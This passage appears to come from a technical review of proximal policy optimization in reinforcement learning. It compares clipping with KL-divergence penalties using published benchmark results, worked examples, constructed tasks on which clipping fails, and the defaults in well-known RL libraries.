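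|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,193 ± 361 | 16 ± 16 | 159 ± 86 |
| CartPole | 478 ± 18 | 484 ± 23 | 492 ± 9 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,955 ± 312 | 2,111 ± 1,066 | 2,207 ± 1,117 |
| Hopper | 2,598 ± 278 | 2,616 ± 208 | 2,236 ± 365 |
| Humanoid | 660 ± 70 | 342 ± 31 | 553 ± 22 |
| LunarLander | 107 ± 8 | 121 ± 12 | 125 ± 20 |
| Walker2d | 3,717 ± 425 | 3,995 ± 402 | 3,639 ± 374 |

The fixed penalty has the higher average on five of the seven tasks, mostly by small margins. On Ant, however, the policies trained with a penalty learned almost nothing, and on Humanoid they did worse than those trained without one. These gaps are too large to be explained by the choice of random seeds. The program normalised rewards, so poor reward scaling is not an obvious explanation either.

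Colletti and Holzinger attribute the gaps to the penalty's single coefficient. A β large enough to restrain the few samples with extreme ratios also restrains the many that don't need it, whereas the clip acts on each sample separately. They also trained a KL version with the per-sample coefficients from their identity, and its results matched the clip's exactly on every task. This confirms the identity in working code but does not establish why the ordinary penalty failed, because the per-sample version is the clip written in another form.

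A simpler explanation is that the penalty had the wrong strength on Ant and Humanoid. Colletti and Holzinger searched for good settings only on CartPole, HalfCheetah and Hopper, where the penalty did about as well as the clip, and reused those settings on Ant and Humanoid. An engineer would have the same difficulty with a new task, so the result still supports the clip as a default, but it does not show that a well-chosen penalty would fail on Ant.

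Colletti and Holzinger also write that later benchmarks reproduce the clip's advantage over the penalty, citing the experiments by Andrychowicz and colleagues as one example. Those experiments did not test the penalty alone, as Colletti and Holzinger note earlier in their paper.

### The results by question

Sorting the experiments by what they compared leaves only one that tests the removal of the penalty from the combined objective.

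| Comparison | Source | Tasks | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip or KL penalty | Schulman and colleagues | 7 MuJoCo | 3 per task and setting | Clip ahead, 0.82 to 0.74 |
| Clip or KL penalty | *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* | 8 MuJoCo | 10 per task and version | With Beta policies, penalty equal or better on most tasks, worse on Humanoid |
| Clip or KL penalty | Cobbe and colleagues | 16 Procgen games | Usually 3 per version | Very similar |
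| Clip or KL penalty | Colletti and Holzinger | 5 MuJoCo, 2 simpler | 5 per task and version | Similar on five tasks, clip far ahead on Ant and ahead on Humanoid |
| Clip, or clip with KL term | Andrychowicz and colleagues | 5 MuJoCo | 3 for each of 4,000 configurations per task | No significant help from the KL term, except on HalfCheetah |

The only direct test is also the largest experiment in the table, which partly makes up for the lack of others. But it covers only simulated robots, and its training runs are short, at one or two million steps.

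### Similar tasks, tuned settings and few seeds

All four MuJoCo studies include HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, so the studies are not independent samples of the problems PPO might face. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* notes that on most of these tasks the reward changes smoothly with the action and has a single peak within the permitted range. A policy that oversteps a little therefore still receives a useful signal about which way to return. On a task with a narrow region of reward, the same overstep might lose much more reward, and a penalty that pulls the policy back could then be more useful.

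The 95th percentile that Andrychowicz and colleagues report describes configurations that work well, so it can miss a benefit to poorly tuned ones. Suppose a KL penalty does nothing at a good learning rate but prevents training from failing when the rate is three times too high. Configurations with the good rate would supply most of the top scores with or without the penalty, so the 95th percentile would barely change. An engineer who cannot try 20 configurations might still value the penalty.

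The 95th percentile is also a fairly imprecise measure for individual regularisers. With about 267 configurations, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly the 92nd to the 97th percentile of the scores. On Ant, scores rise quickly in this range, from 2,158 at the 90th percentile over all configurations to 2,600 at the 95th. A regulariser's 5% or 10% improvement in return on Ant could easily have gone undetected.

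Small numbers of seeds are a bigger problem in the other studies. On HalfCheetah, Colletti and Holzinger's fixed penalty scores 156 points higher than the clip, but the spread between seeds is so large that the data are compatible with anything from about 800 points worse to 1,100 points better. With this much spread, an experiment would need about 250 seeds per version to detect a 10% difference reliably (with 80% power at the 5% significance level). On Hopper, where the runs vary less, about 14 would be enough.

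Rare collapses are even harder to detect, though preventing them is one of the main reasons to limit updates. Andrychowicz and colleagues score each configuration by the median of three agents to reduce the influence of unlucky seeds. If one agent in ten collapses, at least two of the three collapse in only about 3% of configurations, so the median would usually hide the collapses, and a penalty that prevented all of them might appear useless.

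None of these scores can be used to test monotonic improvement either. Andrychowicz and colleagues evaluated the policy every 100,000 steps, about once every 49 rounds, and Schulman and colleagues scored only the last 100 episodes of a run. An update could lower the return and later updates could restore it without the drop appearing in the results.

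## How far the policy moves when only the clip restrains it

Several groups have measured how far each update moves the policy in PPO training when the clip is the only limit. They found individual probability ratios far outside the clip range, even in runs where the average KL divergence stayed small.

### How ratios leave the clip range

At the first gradient step of each round, every ratio is 1 and the clip is inactive. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that the length of this step depends only on the method used to optimise the surrogate, so a single step can move the policy arbitrarily far. Suppose it moves the two-action policy from 50% left to 90%. The ratios are then 1.8 and 0.2, both samples have zero gradient, and the policy stays at 90% for the rest of the round.

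Most steps are much shorter than that, so ratios leave the clip range mainly because samples share parameters. For example, suppose changing one parameter multiplies the odds of going left by the same factor in two states, X and Y. Left is the better action in both, and the old policy picks it 50% of the time in X and 90% of the time in Y.

| Factor on the odds | Left in X | Ratio in X | Left in Y | Ratio in Y |
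|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 90% | 1 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 1.2 | 93.1% | 1.03 |
| 11 | 91.7% | 1.83 | 99% | 1.10 |

With ε = 0.2, the samples from X stop contributing once the factor reaches 1.5. But the ratio for left in Y can never exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so the clip never removes that sample's gradient. That gradient keeps raising the shared parameter, which also raises the probability of left in X. By the time the probability of left in Y reaches 99%, the KL divergence in X is 0.59.

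*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* gives the general condition. If the clip has removed a sample's gradient, a small step on the whole objective still moves that sample's ratio further out whenever

⟨∇L^CLIP, ∇r⟩ · A > 0

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The condition therefore holds when the remaining samples push the parameters the way the clipped sample would have. In a count over a million samples from benchmark tasks, it held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. Momentum has a similar effect, because an optimiser that averages recent gradients keeps moving in a direction for a while after the gradient vanishes.

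The clip also doesn't limit how much the probabilities of actions missing from the batch can change, as the earlier example with three actions showed and as *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. The theorem behind that example comes from *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and also covers Gaussian policies. Suppose the old policy has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the sampled action is 0.5. A new policy with mean 0.28 and standard deviation 0.1 gives that action almost the same probability density, so the ratio is about 1, but the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is about 51.

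Ratios can also move against the advantage. Karpel, Sabach and colleagues (2025), in *Directional-Clamp PPO*, measured how often this happens on MuJoCo tasks. On average, about 40% of samples with a positive advantage had become less probable, and 35% of those with a negative advantage had become more probable. Updates that ignored the advantages would give about 50%. Most of these moves were small, and only 6% to 7% of samples had moved the wrong way by more than a chosen margin. Karpel and colleagues attribute the problem to noisy advantages and small minibatches. The clip leaves these samples their full gradient, which pushes them back, but evidently not always strongly enough.

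### Measured ratios and KL divergence

*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* reports maximum ratios above 4 on all its MuJoCo tasks, although the upper limit of the clip range was 1.2. On Hopper, Reacher and Walker2d, over 30% of all ratios were outside the clip range at the end of a round. The maximum KL divergence also grew during training.

Sun and colleagues found a similar spread on Ant. In their best run with clipping, which used ε = 0.1 and a learning rate that declined to zero, ratios ranged from about 0.007 to 4.5. When the program made more passes over each batch, the ratios grew without bound, even with the same clip range and learning-rate schedule.

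Engstrom and colleagues measured the maximum ratio and the mean KL divergence on Humanoid. The maximum ratio repeatedly exceeded 1+ε, but the mean KL stayed below 0.07, the limit they used for TRPO on this task. Measurements on fresh data were similar. A single sample can push the maximum above 1+ε while barely changing the mean KL over the batch.

However, the limit of 0.07 is generous, because the KL divergence could not have exceeded about 0.02 if every ratio had stayed between 0.8 and 1.2. The agents also had well-tuned settings, so the result doesn't show that clipping keeps the mean KL divergence low in a badly tuned run.

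Engstrom and colleagues also found that how the KL divergence changed over training depended on more than the clip. In standard PPO, the divergence rose until about halfway through training and then fell, but it kept rising in a stripped-down version with the same clipped objective. The stripped-down version used a fixed learning rate, which may explain the difference.

### Clipping against a quadratic penalty

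Xie and colleagues compared the clip with SPO, whose quadratic penalty pulls each ratio back toward the edge of the clip range. They trained policy networks with three and seven layers on six MuJoCo tasks, using five seeds each and changing nothing else. For each task, they recorded the largest batch average of |r − 1| during training.

| | Clip, 3 layers | SPO, 3 layers | Clip, 7 layers | SPO, 7 layers |
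|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the six deviations | 0.16 | 0.07 | 113 | 0.16 |
| Highest of the six deviations | 3,690 | 0.18 | 4,019 | 0.19 |
| Tasks with a higher return than the other method | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

With three layers, the clip kept the average ratio deviation between 0.16 and 0.23 on four of the six tasks, and the clipped policy had a higher return than SPO on three of those four. On the other two tasks, the deviation reached the thousands. The clipped policy's return on one of them was 795, against 2,870 for SPO, but on the other it was only 6% lower than SPO's, so very large ratios do not always cause a large drop in return.

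The true average of |r − 1| is twice the total variation distance, so it cannot exceed 2. Batch averages in the thousands must come from a few enormous ratios. In a batch of 2,048 samples, a single ratio of about 7.6 million would produce an average of 3,690. Such a ratio could arise if a Gaussian policy became very narrow around actions in its own training batch.

With seven-layer networks, clipping no longer kept the policy's deviation small on any of the six tasks, and its returns fell on all of them. SPO kept the deviation below 0.2. Xie and colleagues did not change the learning rate or other settings when they deepened the networks, so the experiment does not show that clipping fails on deep networks in general. A lower learning rate might have prevented much of the drift.

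In the Atari training runs in *No Representation, No Trust* (2024), ratios fell far below 1−ε around the time the network's internal features deteriorated, for example because many neurons had stopped responding. The paper's explanation is that a degraded network has similar gradients for different samples. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* predicts that ratios keep moving outward under that condition. The larger drift might then damage the features further. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational.

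### Training without the clip

Engstrom and colleagues also tested how much of PPO's success comes from the clip. OpenAI's PPO code included several additions that the PPO paper barely mentioned, such as rescaling rewards and observations, lowering the learning rate over time and initialising the networks in a special way. The researchers trained PPO and TRPO with and without such additions, and PPO with the additions but no clip. Each score below is an average over at least 80 agents.

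| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO without the clip | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

On Hopper, the additions raised PPO's score by 17% and TRPO's by 21%, but the two algorithms differed by only 2% when both used them. On Humanoid, TRPO with the additions scored 28% higher than PPO, so a limit on the average KL divergence can do better than the clip. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the limits, because the researchers tuned the choice of additions for TRPO but used the standard set for PPO.

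Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the clip is not necessary for high performance. The scores support this on Hopper and Humanoid, where the 95% confidence intervals with and without the clip overlap. On Walker2d, removing the clip lowered the score by 13%, and the intervals don't overlap.

The optimiser settings still restrained the policy's movement in the unclipped version. The settings selected for training without the clip included policy learning rates 5 to 7.5 times lower than PPO's and limits on the size of the gradient, which their PPO runs did not have. The program still made ten passes over each batch, but with much shorter steps.

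This probably explains why *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* reached the opposite conclusion. In its experiments, removing the clip or widening it to ε = 0.6 made training fail on every task, with large fluctuations in reward. The paper lists a learning rate of 0.0003 for MuJoCo, 4 to 15 times higher than the rates Engstrom and colleagues found for training without a clip. Clipping seems essential at ordinary learning rates but largely replaceable at low ones.

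### Whether a tighter limit improves returns

If reducing drift beyond the clip range raises returns, the drift was harmful. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* tested two ways of reducing it. The first, rollback, reverses the slope of the objective outside the clip range, so the gradient from a sample there pushes its probability ratio back toward the range.

The second, Truly PPO, replaces the clip with a KL penalty toward the old policy. For each sample, it subtracts 5 · KL(π_old ‖ π_new) only if the divergence in that state exceeds a threshold, usually 0.03, and the sample's term r · A is at least as high as at the start of the round. The paper proves monotonic improvement for a version that uses the largest divergence over all states, but the proof requires the TRPO coefficient C, which is usually far larger than 5.

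The scores are average rewards over the last 40% of episodes, with ten seeds per task.

| Task | Clip | Clip with rollback | Truly PPO | Adaptive KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6,621 | 7,344 | 6,857 | 3,612 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,600 | 4,618 | 5,159 | 4,868 |
| Walker2d | 3,276 | 3,850 | 4,085 | 3,524 |
| Hopper | 2,849 | 3,014 | 3,264 | 3,019 |
| Swimmer | 100 | 116 | 94 | 94 |
| Reacher | −6.7 | −7.8 | −6.4 | −6.8 |

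Truly PPO scored higher than the clip on five of the six tasks, by 25% on Walker2d and 15% on Hopper. The ordinary adaptive penalty did somewhat better than the clip on three tasks but scored only a little over half as much as the clip on Humanoid. Some of the gain from the new methods may come from tuning, since they had separate settings for Humanoid while the clip used ε = 0.2 on every task.

Sun and colleagues proposed early stopping policy optimization (ESPO), which maximises L^CPI without a clip and limits drift by stopping reuse of a batch once the average of |r − 1| exceeds 0.25. They derive this measure from a lower bound on performance, but they note that the bound's coefficient would make the steps too small, so they chose the threshold empirically. An average deviation of 0.25 corresponds to a KL divergence of at least 0.03. The method therefore allows fairly large updates, provided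 the change is spread over many samples.

In experiments with five seeds per task, ESPO did much better than clipped PPO on Ant, Humanoid, HumanoidStandup and Walker2d. Another baseline tested the clip more directly by keeping it and also stopping each round when the estimated KL divergence passed 0.01. This combination kept the ratios bounded and clearly outperformed the clip alone on Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid and HumanoidStandup.

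These results seem to conflict with the large experiment by Andrychowicz and colleagues, in which adding a KL term to the clip helped only on HalfCheetah. One possible reason is that Sun and colleagues reused each batch more. They list up to 20 passes in minibatches of 32, or 1,280 gradient steps per batch, against 320 for Andrychowicz and colleagues. But they write that clipped PPO ran with its published defaults, so it may have taken fewer steps.

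Tuning is another possible reason. Andrychowicz and colleagues judged each regulariser by configurations that worked well, and in those the learning rate probably already kept the policy from moving too far. Xie and colleagues and Karpel and colleagues both report higher returns from controlling the ratios more tightly, but each group was proposing its own method and had more reason to tune it than to tune the clipped baseline.

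### Explanations of why the clip usually suffices

The usual explanation is that the clip removes most of the incentive to move the policy, so a second limit adds little. Ablations have tested part of this explanation. At ordinary learning rates, training without the clip fails, so the clip clearly restrains the policy. The exact clip range matters less. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that 0.2 and 0.3 did reasonably well on all five of their tasks, and that 0.1 or 0.5 did better on some. None of these experiments tested the further claim that the clip makes a KL penalty redundant, which is still a conjecture.

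Short steps have the strongest experimental support as a reason why drift stays tolerable. Sun and colleagues showed directly that the ratios depend on the number of passes. They also found that clipped PPO with a fixed learning rate soon stopped improving on harder tasks such as Ant and Humanoid, and that lowering the rate during training helped. Engstrom and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of a declining learning rate and three other additions on Humanoid and Walker2d, and PPO reached its highest scores only with the declining rate. Their runs without the clip show that a low learning rate can provide much of the clip's effect, though they did not test whether it also removes the need for a KL penalty.

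Limits on the size of the gradient probably matter much less. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that a limit helped slightly and that its exact value made little difference, and the PPO runs of Engstrom and colleagues did well without one. The reason may be that these programs use the Adam optimiser, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. Shrinking all gradients by the same factor therefore barely shortens the steps, so a limit helps mainly against sudden spikes.

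Programs also normalise the advantages, which keeps the strength of the updates steady from batch to batch. This better explains how a fixed penalty can work across tasks than why the clip works without a penalty. Andrychowicz and colleagues switched normalisation within each minibatch on and off, and it hardly affected performance. This is unsurprising, because the right clip range, unlike the right β, does not depend on the scale of the advantages, and Adam largely cancels any change in gradient size.

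Larger batches may help too, since they reduce the noise that moves ratios in the wrong direction. Sun and colleagues found that averaging gradients over ten parallel workers greatly improved clipped PPO on Ant, Humanoid and HumanoidStandup. They suggest that training at this scale may explain PPO's success in complex games, but did not test this in any game.

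## Test problems on which clipping fails

Clipping usually does about as well as a KL penalty on the standard robot tasks, so some researchers have built small problems on which the two perform differently. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt) describes the best-known ones, three tasks on which clipped PPO fails.

In each task, the agent picks one action, receives a reward immediately, and reaches no later states, so the surrogate would be exact with an infinitely large batch. The missing lower bound on performance therefore doesn't cause the failures. Two of them come from learning on small, noisy samples, and the third comes mainly from the policy's starting point.

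Hsu and colleagues collected 512 actions per round and made ten passes over them in minibatches of 32, for a total of 160 gradient steps. The learning rate was 0.1, more than 300 times the rate they used for simulated robots. They chose this rate to make the failures appear within a few rounds, and they report similar failures at other learning rates and batch sizes.

### A narrow band of reward

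In the simplest task, an action is a single number. Actions between −1.0 and −0.8 earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, with a little noise added. Clipped PPO with a Gaussian policy soon concentrates on the rewarded range, but after about ten rounds the policy drifts away and the reward drops.

The trouble starts with the policy's shrinking standard deviation σ. The gradient of an action's log-probability with respect to the policy's mean μ is

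(a − μ) / σ²

For a Gaussian policy with standard deviation σ, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean has magnitude 2/σ at an action two standard deviations from the mean, so it grows from 2 at σ = 1 to 40 at σ = 0.05. The same shift of the mean also changes a narrow policy more. If the mean moves by 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.005 at σ = 1 but 2 at σ = 0.05. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales gradients, offsets much of the growth in the gradient but not the narrow policy's greater sensitivity to shifts of the mean.

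Late in training, then, one unusual action can move the policy out of the band. Clipping cannot undo this, because a clipped sample contributes no gradient. The next batch is almost all noise, because the policy is now so narrow that it rarely samples actions in the band. With σ = 0.05 and a mean that has slipped from −0.9 to −0.6, only about one batch in 60 would contain a rewarded action.

A KL penalty toward the old policy counteracts that slip of 0.3 before the program collects new data. At σ = 0.05, the slip has a KL divergence of 18, so with β = 1 the penalty subtracts 18 from an objective in which actions earn only about 1, and the resulting gradient pushes the mean back. With β fixed, the same shift in the mean incurs a larger penalty as the policy narrows. Hsu and colleagues found that the penalty made PPO more robust on this task, although the convergence proofs for KL-penalised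 PPO do not cover Gaussian policies.

*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia et al., 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, the gradient of the clipped objective grows at least as fast as 1/σ, and its curvature at least as fast as 1/σ², as the policy narrows. In a test on a simulated robot arm, with σ reset every 500 rounds, the measured growth closely matched the theory.

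Grieco and colleagues also studied Slippery Ant, a robot task in which the friction of the ground changes every two million steps. Standard PPO collapsed there as σ shrank. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to σ² prevented the collapse, but rewards stalled at slightly above 2,000, against about 4,000 for the better methods. When they instead made σ follow the values from a successful run that used weight regularisation, clipped PPO did about as well as that run. Narrow policies can therefore cause trouble on larger tasks too, and keeping σ from shrinking remedies this without a KL term.

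### Many actions and one best choice

The second task has a fixed list of actions. Half of them earn 0, one earns 1, and the rest earn 0.5. Hsu and colleagues ran each setting 20 times and counted a run as a success if the best action had a probability of at least 95% after 50 rounds.

| Actions | Learning rate | Successful runs with clip | Successful runs with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | About 50% | 100% |
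| 100 | 0.001 | 85% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | Under 10% | About 30% |

The penalty in the middle row is the reverse one, KL(π_new ‖ π_old), which did slightly better than KL(π_old ‖ π_new). That row is weak evidence by itself, since three failures in 20 runs against none could easily be chance. The difference in the top row is large enough that it is unlikely to be chance.

Hsu and colleagues attribute the failures to which actions the policy happens to sample. If the data contain only bad and mediocre actions, the clipped objective raises the probability of the mediocre ones by as much as the clip range allows. This makes the policy less likely to try the best action. With 100 equally likely actions, a minibatch of 32 misses the best one 72% of the time. The full batch of 512 almost always includes it at first, but if its probability falls from 1% to 0.1%, the batch misses it 60% of the time.

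Clipping also fails to favor an excellent action over a mediocre but above-average one. Suppose the policy starts with 100 equally likely actions and the advantage estimates are exact. L^CLIP reaches its maximum once every above-average action is 20% more probable and every other action is 20% less probable. The odds of choosing the best action over the mediocre one are then unchanged. A reverse KL penalty with β = 1 multiplies those odds by e^0.5, about 1.65, in every round.

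With 1,000 actions, the penalty often fails too, because a policy cannot learn from an action it never tries. The first batch contains the best action only about 40% of the time, close to the penalty's success rate of 30%. Larger batches would help here, but Hsu and colleagues point out that in a task with many states, a batch would need to cover every action in every state.

An earlier paper, *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019), describes a similar weakness, which is that a fixed clip range lets common actions gain more probability than rare ones. With ε = 0.2, an action with probability 60% can gain 12 percentage points in a round, but one with probability 20% can gain only 4. In the paper's three-action example, the best action starts at 20% and the second-best at 60%. After one idealised update on one sampled action, the best action's expected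 probability falls to 17.6%.

Clipped PPO settled on an inferior action in three of ten runs on this task and in two of ten runs on a task with continuous actions. A plain policy gradient found the best action, which suggests that clipping caused the failures.

Their fix keeps the clip but widens its range for rare actions, up to the largest ratio that a KL limit would allow. With a limit of 0.02, an action with 50% probability could become about 1.2 times as likely in one round, and an action with 1% probability about 4.5 times as likely. This version found the best action in almost every run, so this kind of failure can be fixed without a KL penalty.

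### Two peaks, and the case for Beta policies

In the remaining task of Hsu and colleagues, the reward has peaks of 1.1 at −2 and 0.9 at +1. A Gaussian policy that starts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 settles near the lower peak.

The main cause here is the gradient of the expected reward, not clipping. At the start, the exact gradient pulls the mean toward +1 with a strength of 0.25 and toward −2 with a strength of 0.21. Even with no clip and unlimited data, the policy would therefore start by moving toward +1, the wrong direction. A KL penalty would slow this movement but not reverse it, and Hsu and colleagues recommend the penalty only for the other two tasks.

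For this task they recommend a Beta policy, which can start almost uniform over its interval. A uniform policy between −5 and 5 collects slightly more reward from the better peak, and in their test the Beta policy learned to choose that peak. But they note that a wide region of fairly good actions could still draw a Beta policy away from a narrow region of excellent ones.

The Beta policy also succeeds on the narrow-band task without a KL term, because it weights the sampled actions more evenly. Its interval was set wider than the rewarded band so that the policy could not succeed just because its limits were in the right place. The failure on this task therefore depends on combining clipping with a Gaussian policy.

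Other tests of Beta policies have had mixed results. *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2021) found that Beta policies trained with PPO earned more reward than Gaussian ones on two control tasks. In a car-racing game, Beta policies raised the success rate by 63%. *Discretizing Continuous Action Space for On-Policy Optimization* (2019) found no consistent gain from Beta policies, which tended to produce numerical errors when updates were large. Wang and colleagues saw much the same behaviour with Beta policies as with Gaussian ones on their continuous task.

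### Why standard benchmarks hide these failures

Most MuJoCo tasks lack the features that make clipping fail. OpenAI's Gym, the usual package of these tasks, limits each action, commonly to between −1 and 1, so the policy cannot move far from the useful range. Within that range, the reward is mostly smooth with a single peak. Many programs also use one standard deviation for all states, which Hsu and colleagues say keeps the standard deviation from shrinking quickly.

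The problem with long lists of actions doesn't show up in Atari games, which offer only 3 to 18 actions. Failures may be more likely in real applications. Hsu and colleagues mention robots that earn a reward only for inserting a cable or stacking two blocks. They also note that several prominent PPO projects, including one that trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, divided continuous actions into discrete steps, possibly to avoid the problems of Gaussian policies.

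These small tasks do not show that a KL penalty is safer in general. A policy trained with the penalty and a single coefficient learned almost nothing on Ant, where Colletti and Holzinger think the policy has to move far from its starting point.

### When the network's features collapse

Clipped PPO can also fail on the standard benchmarks if training continues long enough. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla and colleagues trained PPO on six Atari games and four MuJoCo robots with a constant learning rate. They tracked the feature rank, roughly the number of independent signals in the network's last hidden layer. The policy network's rank fell in five of the six games, and performance collapsed in three games and on three of the four robots. The collapse came sooner when they made more passes over each batch.

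After a collapse, nearly all neurons in that layer are inactive, so the policy gives the same action probabilities in every state. These probabilities are close to uniform, so the policy looks as if it is still exploring. The policy does not recover because the network has also lost much of its ability to learn new outputs.

The clip loses its effect because samples from different states now have similar gradients. Moalla and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has only one feature left. Suppose the feature's value in state y is three times its value in state x, and the same action is good in both states and starts with a probability of 50%. By the time the ratio in x reaches 1.2, the ratio in y is about 1.54. In a healthy network, different states use different features, so updates interfere less.

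To test whether the features matter, the researchers added a penalty on changes in the last hidden layer relative to the old policy's network. On the games Phoenix and NameThisGame, this kept more features active, reduced how much the ratios strayed outside the clip range and prevented the collapses. The result is evidence that deteriorating features contribute to the collapses. It is weaker evidence about a KL penalty, which compares action probabilities and might not stop the features from deteriorating. The networks were also small and had no normalisation layers, so larger modern networks may behave differently.

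### Changing tasks

*Local Guidance, Global Impact* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tested PPO on a sequence of levels from the Procgen game StarPilot. Clipped PPO could learn each level from scratch, but its performance collapsed when it moved from one level to the next. Widening the clip range did not help, and neither did randomly perturbing the network to restore its capacity to learn.

Their results for divergence penalties conflict. In one experiment, a reverse KL penalty and a penalty based on squared ratio changes both improved on standard PPO across ten levels. In another, three fixed KL coefficients and one declining coefficient all led to collapse. Liu and colleagues argue that a penalty that keeps growing with distance stops the policy from reaching very different behaviour. That can only be part of the explanation, because a penalty toward the old policy resets to zero in every round,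 so it can slow the move to a new behaviour but cannot keep the policy at an old one.

### Adding a penalty without removing the clip

Most of these tests replace the clip with a KL penalty. Hsu and colleagues compare the clip with a penalty based on each direction of the KL divergence, but never combine the clip and a penalty. Their results show that a penalty can succeed where the clip fails, but not whether to use both.

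Adding a KL penalty to the clip may help on some tasks more than others. In the narrow-band task, the clip fails because nothing pulls the policy back after a large step, and an added penalty would do that. With many actions, the clip would still limit how fast the probability of the best action can rise. In the idealised 100-action example, a reverse KL penalty with β = 2 and no clip multiplies the odds of the best action over a mediocre one by 1.28 per round. With the clip kept, the factor drops to about 1.07. With the clip and β = 1, the odds do not change, because both actions stop at the edge of the clip range. An added penalty might therefore do little for the many-action failure, which is the one a penalty without the clip fixes best.

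Two studies come closer to the missing comparison. In one, Liu and colleagues kept the clip and added a penalty that levels off for large ratios. This combination did best on all their benchmarks, but the penalty is not a KL divergence, and they attribute the gain to its levelling off.

*CPGD* (2025) reports a test of GRPO, a relative of PPO, on a model that handles text and images. Training with the usual clip became unstable and collapsed partway through. Adding a penalty on policy drift kept the ratios in a reasonable range and prevented the collapse. A second clip, which limits the ratios that the usual one leaves free, also reduced the instability, so the benefit may come from controlling extreme ratios, whatever the method.

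## What PPO software does by default

Engineers who use PPO through a software library usually inherit its choice of clip or penalty. In six of eight well-known libraries, the default loss has a clip and no KL penalty toward the old policy. RLlib uses both, and the general PPO class in TF-Agents uses the penalty with the clip switched off. Some of the six libraries still use the KL divergence to end a round of updates early or to adjust the learning rate, so the clip is not always the only limit on how far the policy moves.

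### Defaults in eight libraries

| Library | Version or date | Old-policy KL term in the loss | Default coefficient | Other use of KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Baselines, ppo1 | 2017, now obsolete | Probably not | None | Logged |
| OpenAI Baselines, ppo2 | 2017 | No | None | Logged |
| Spinning Up | Undated | No | None | Logged; ends policy training above 0.015 |
| Stable-Baselines3 | 2.9.0, June 2026 | No | None | Logged; early stopping available but off |
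| CleanRL | Undated | No | None | Logged |
| RLlib | Undated | Yes, with the clip | 0.2, adaptive | Logged |
| TF-Agents, general class | Undated | Yes, with the clip off | 1.0, adaptive | Extra penalty above 0.02 |
| TorchRL | Undated | No | None | Reported as a diagnostic |
| RSL-RL | Undated | No | None | Adjusts the learning rate toward a KL of 0.01 |

*Stable Baselines3 Documentation* (2026) has a release number and a date, but most of the other libraries publish undated documentation, and their defaults may change.

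OpenAI released its first PPO code, PPO1, in the Baselines library in 2017. It soon added PPO2, which runs about three times as fast on Atari games, and OpenAI's list of the library's algorithms now labels PPO1 obsolete. PPO1 was probably a clipped version too, because the PPO1 class in Stable Baselines, a fork of the OpenAI code, has a clip range of 0.2 and no setting for a KL coefficient. TensorFlow's developers, however, link to PPO1 as the KL-penalty version of PPO.

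RLlib, the reinforcement learning library of the distributed computing system Ray, is the clearest exception. Its default settings in the source code combine a clip range of 0.3 with a KL penalty whose coefficient starts at 0.2 and adjusts to keep the KL divergence near 0.01. Users can easily miss the penalty because the library's overview, *Algorithms*, mentions only a clipped objective. In the Ray forum thread *Tradeoff between*, andoma asked why RLlib had settings for both methods when PPO supposedly used one or the other, and another user confirmed that RLlib uses both.

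RLlib's penalty is weak at first, with β starting at 0.2. In the two-action state with advantages of +1 and −1, β must exceed about 3 for the penalty to stop the policy before a clip of 0.3 does. RLlib multiplies β by 1.5 after a round in which the divergence is more than twice the target, so it would take seven such rounds in a row to raise β above that threshold.

According to TensorFlow, its reinforcement learning library, TF-Agents, supports clipping, a KL penalty, or both. The library's general PPO class has an adaptive KL penalty and a second KL term. When the average divergence exceeds 0.02, the second term adds 1,000 times the square of the excess to the loss. At a divergence of 0.047, the adaptive penalty with β = 1 adds 0.047 to the loss, while the second term adds 0.73. The written description gives the second term's coefficient a default of 0, but the code signature sets it to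 1,000. The library also has a separate class for clipping, which TensorFlow's developers modelled on PPO2.

In TorchRL, PyTorch's *torchrl.trainers.algorithms.configs.objectives.PPOLossConfig* selects the clipped loss by default, with the KL-penalised loss and a plain PPO loss as alternatives. The configuration also includes β, which defaults to 1, but TorchRL passes it on only if the user selects the KL-penalised loss, so setting β without changing the loss type adds no penalty.

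### Three uses of KL outside the loss

#### A logged diagnostic

The simplest use of the divergence is to log it and continue training whatever its value, leaving any response to the engineer.

Most programs estimate the KL divergence from the sampled actions alone. CleanRL, a collection of single-file implementations, logs the average of −ln r, where r is the probability ratio. Stable-Baselines3 averages (r − 1) − ln r. Both have the same expected value because r averages 1 under the old policy, but the second is never negative and is much less noisy when r is close to 1.

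Suppose the probability of going left has risen from 50% to 65%, so the true divergence is 0.047, and a sample of 100 actions happens to contain 60 lefts. The first estimate is −0.015 and the second is 0.045. A program that relied on the first estimate would not detect the divergence in this sample.

#### Early stopping

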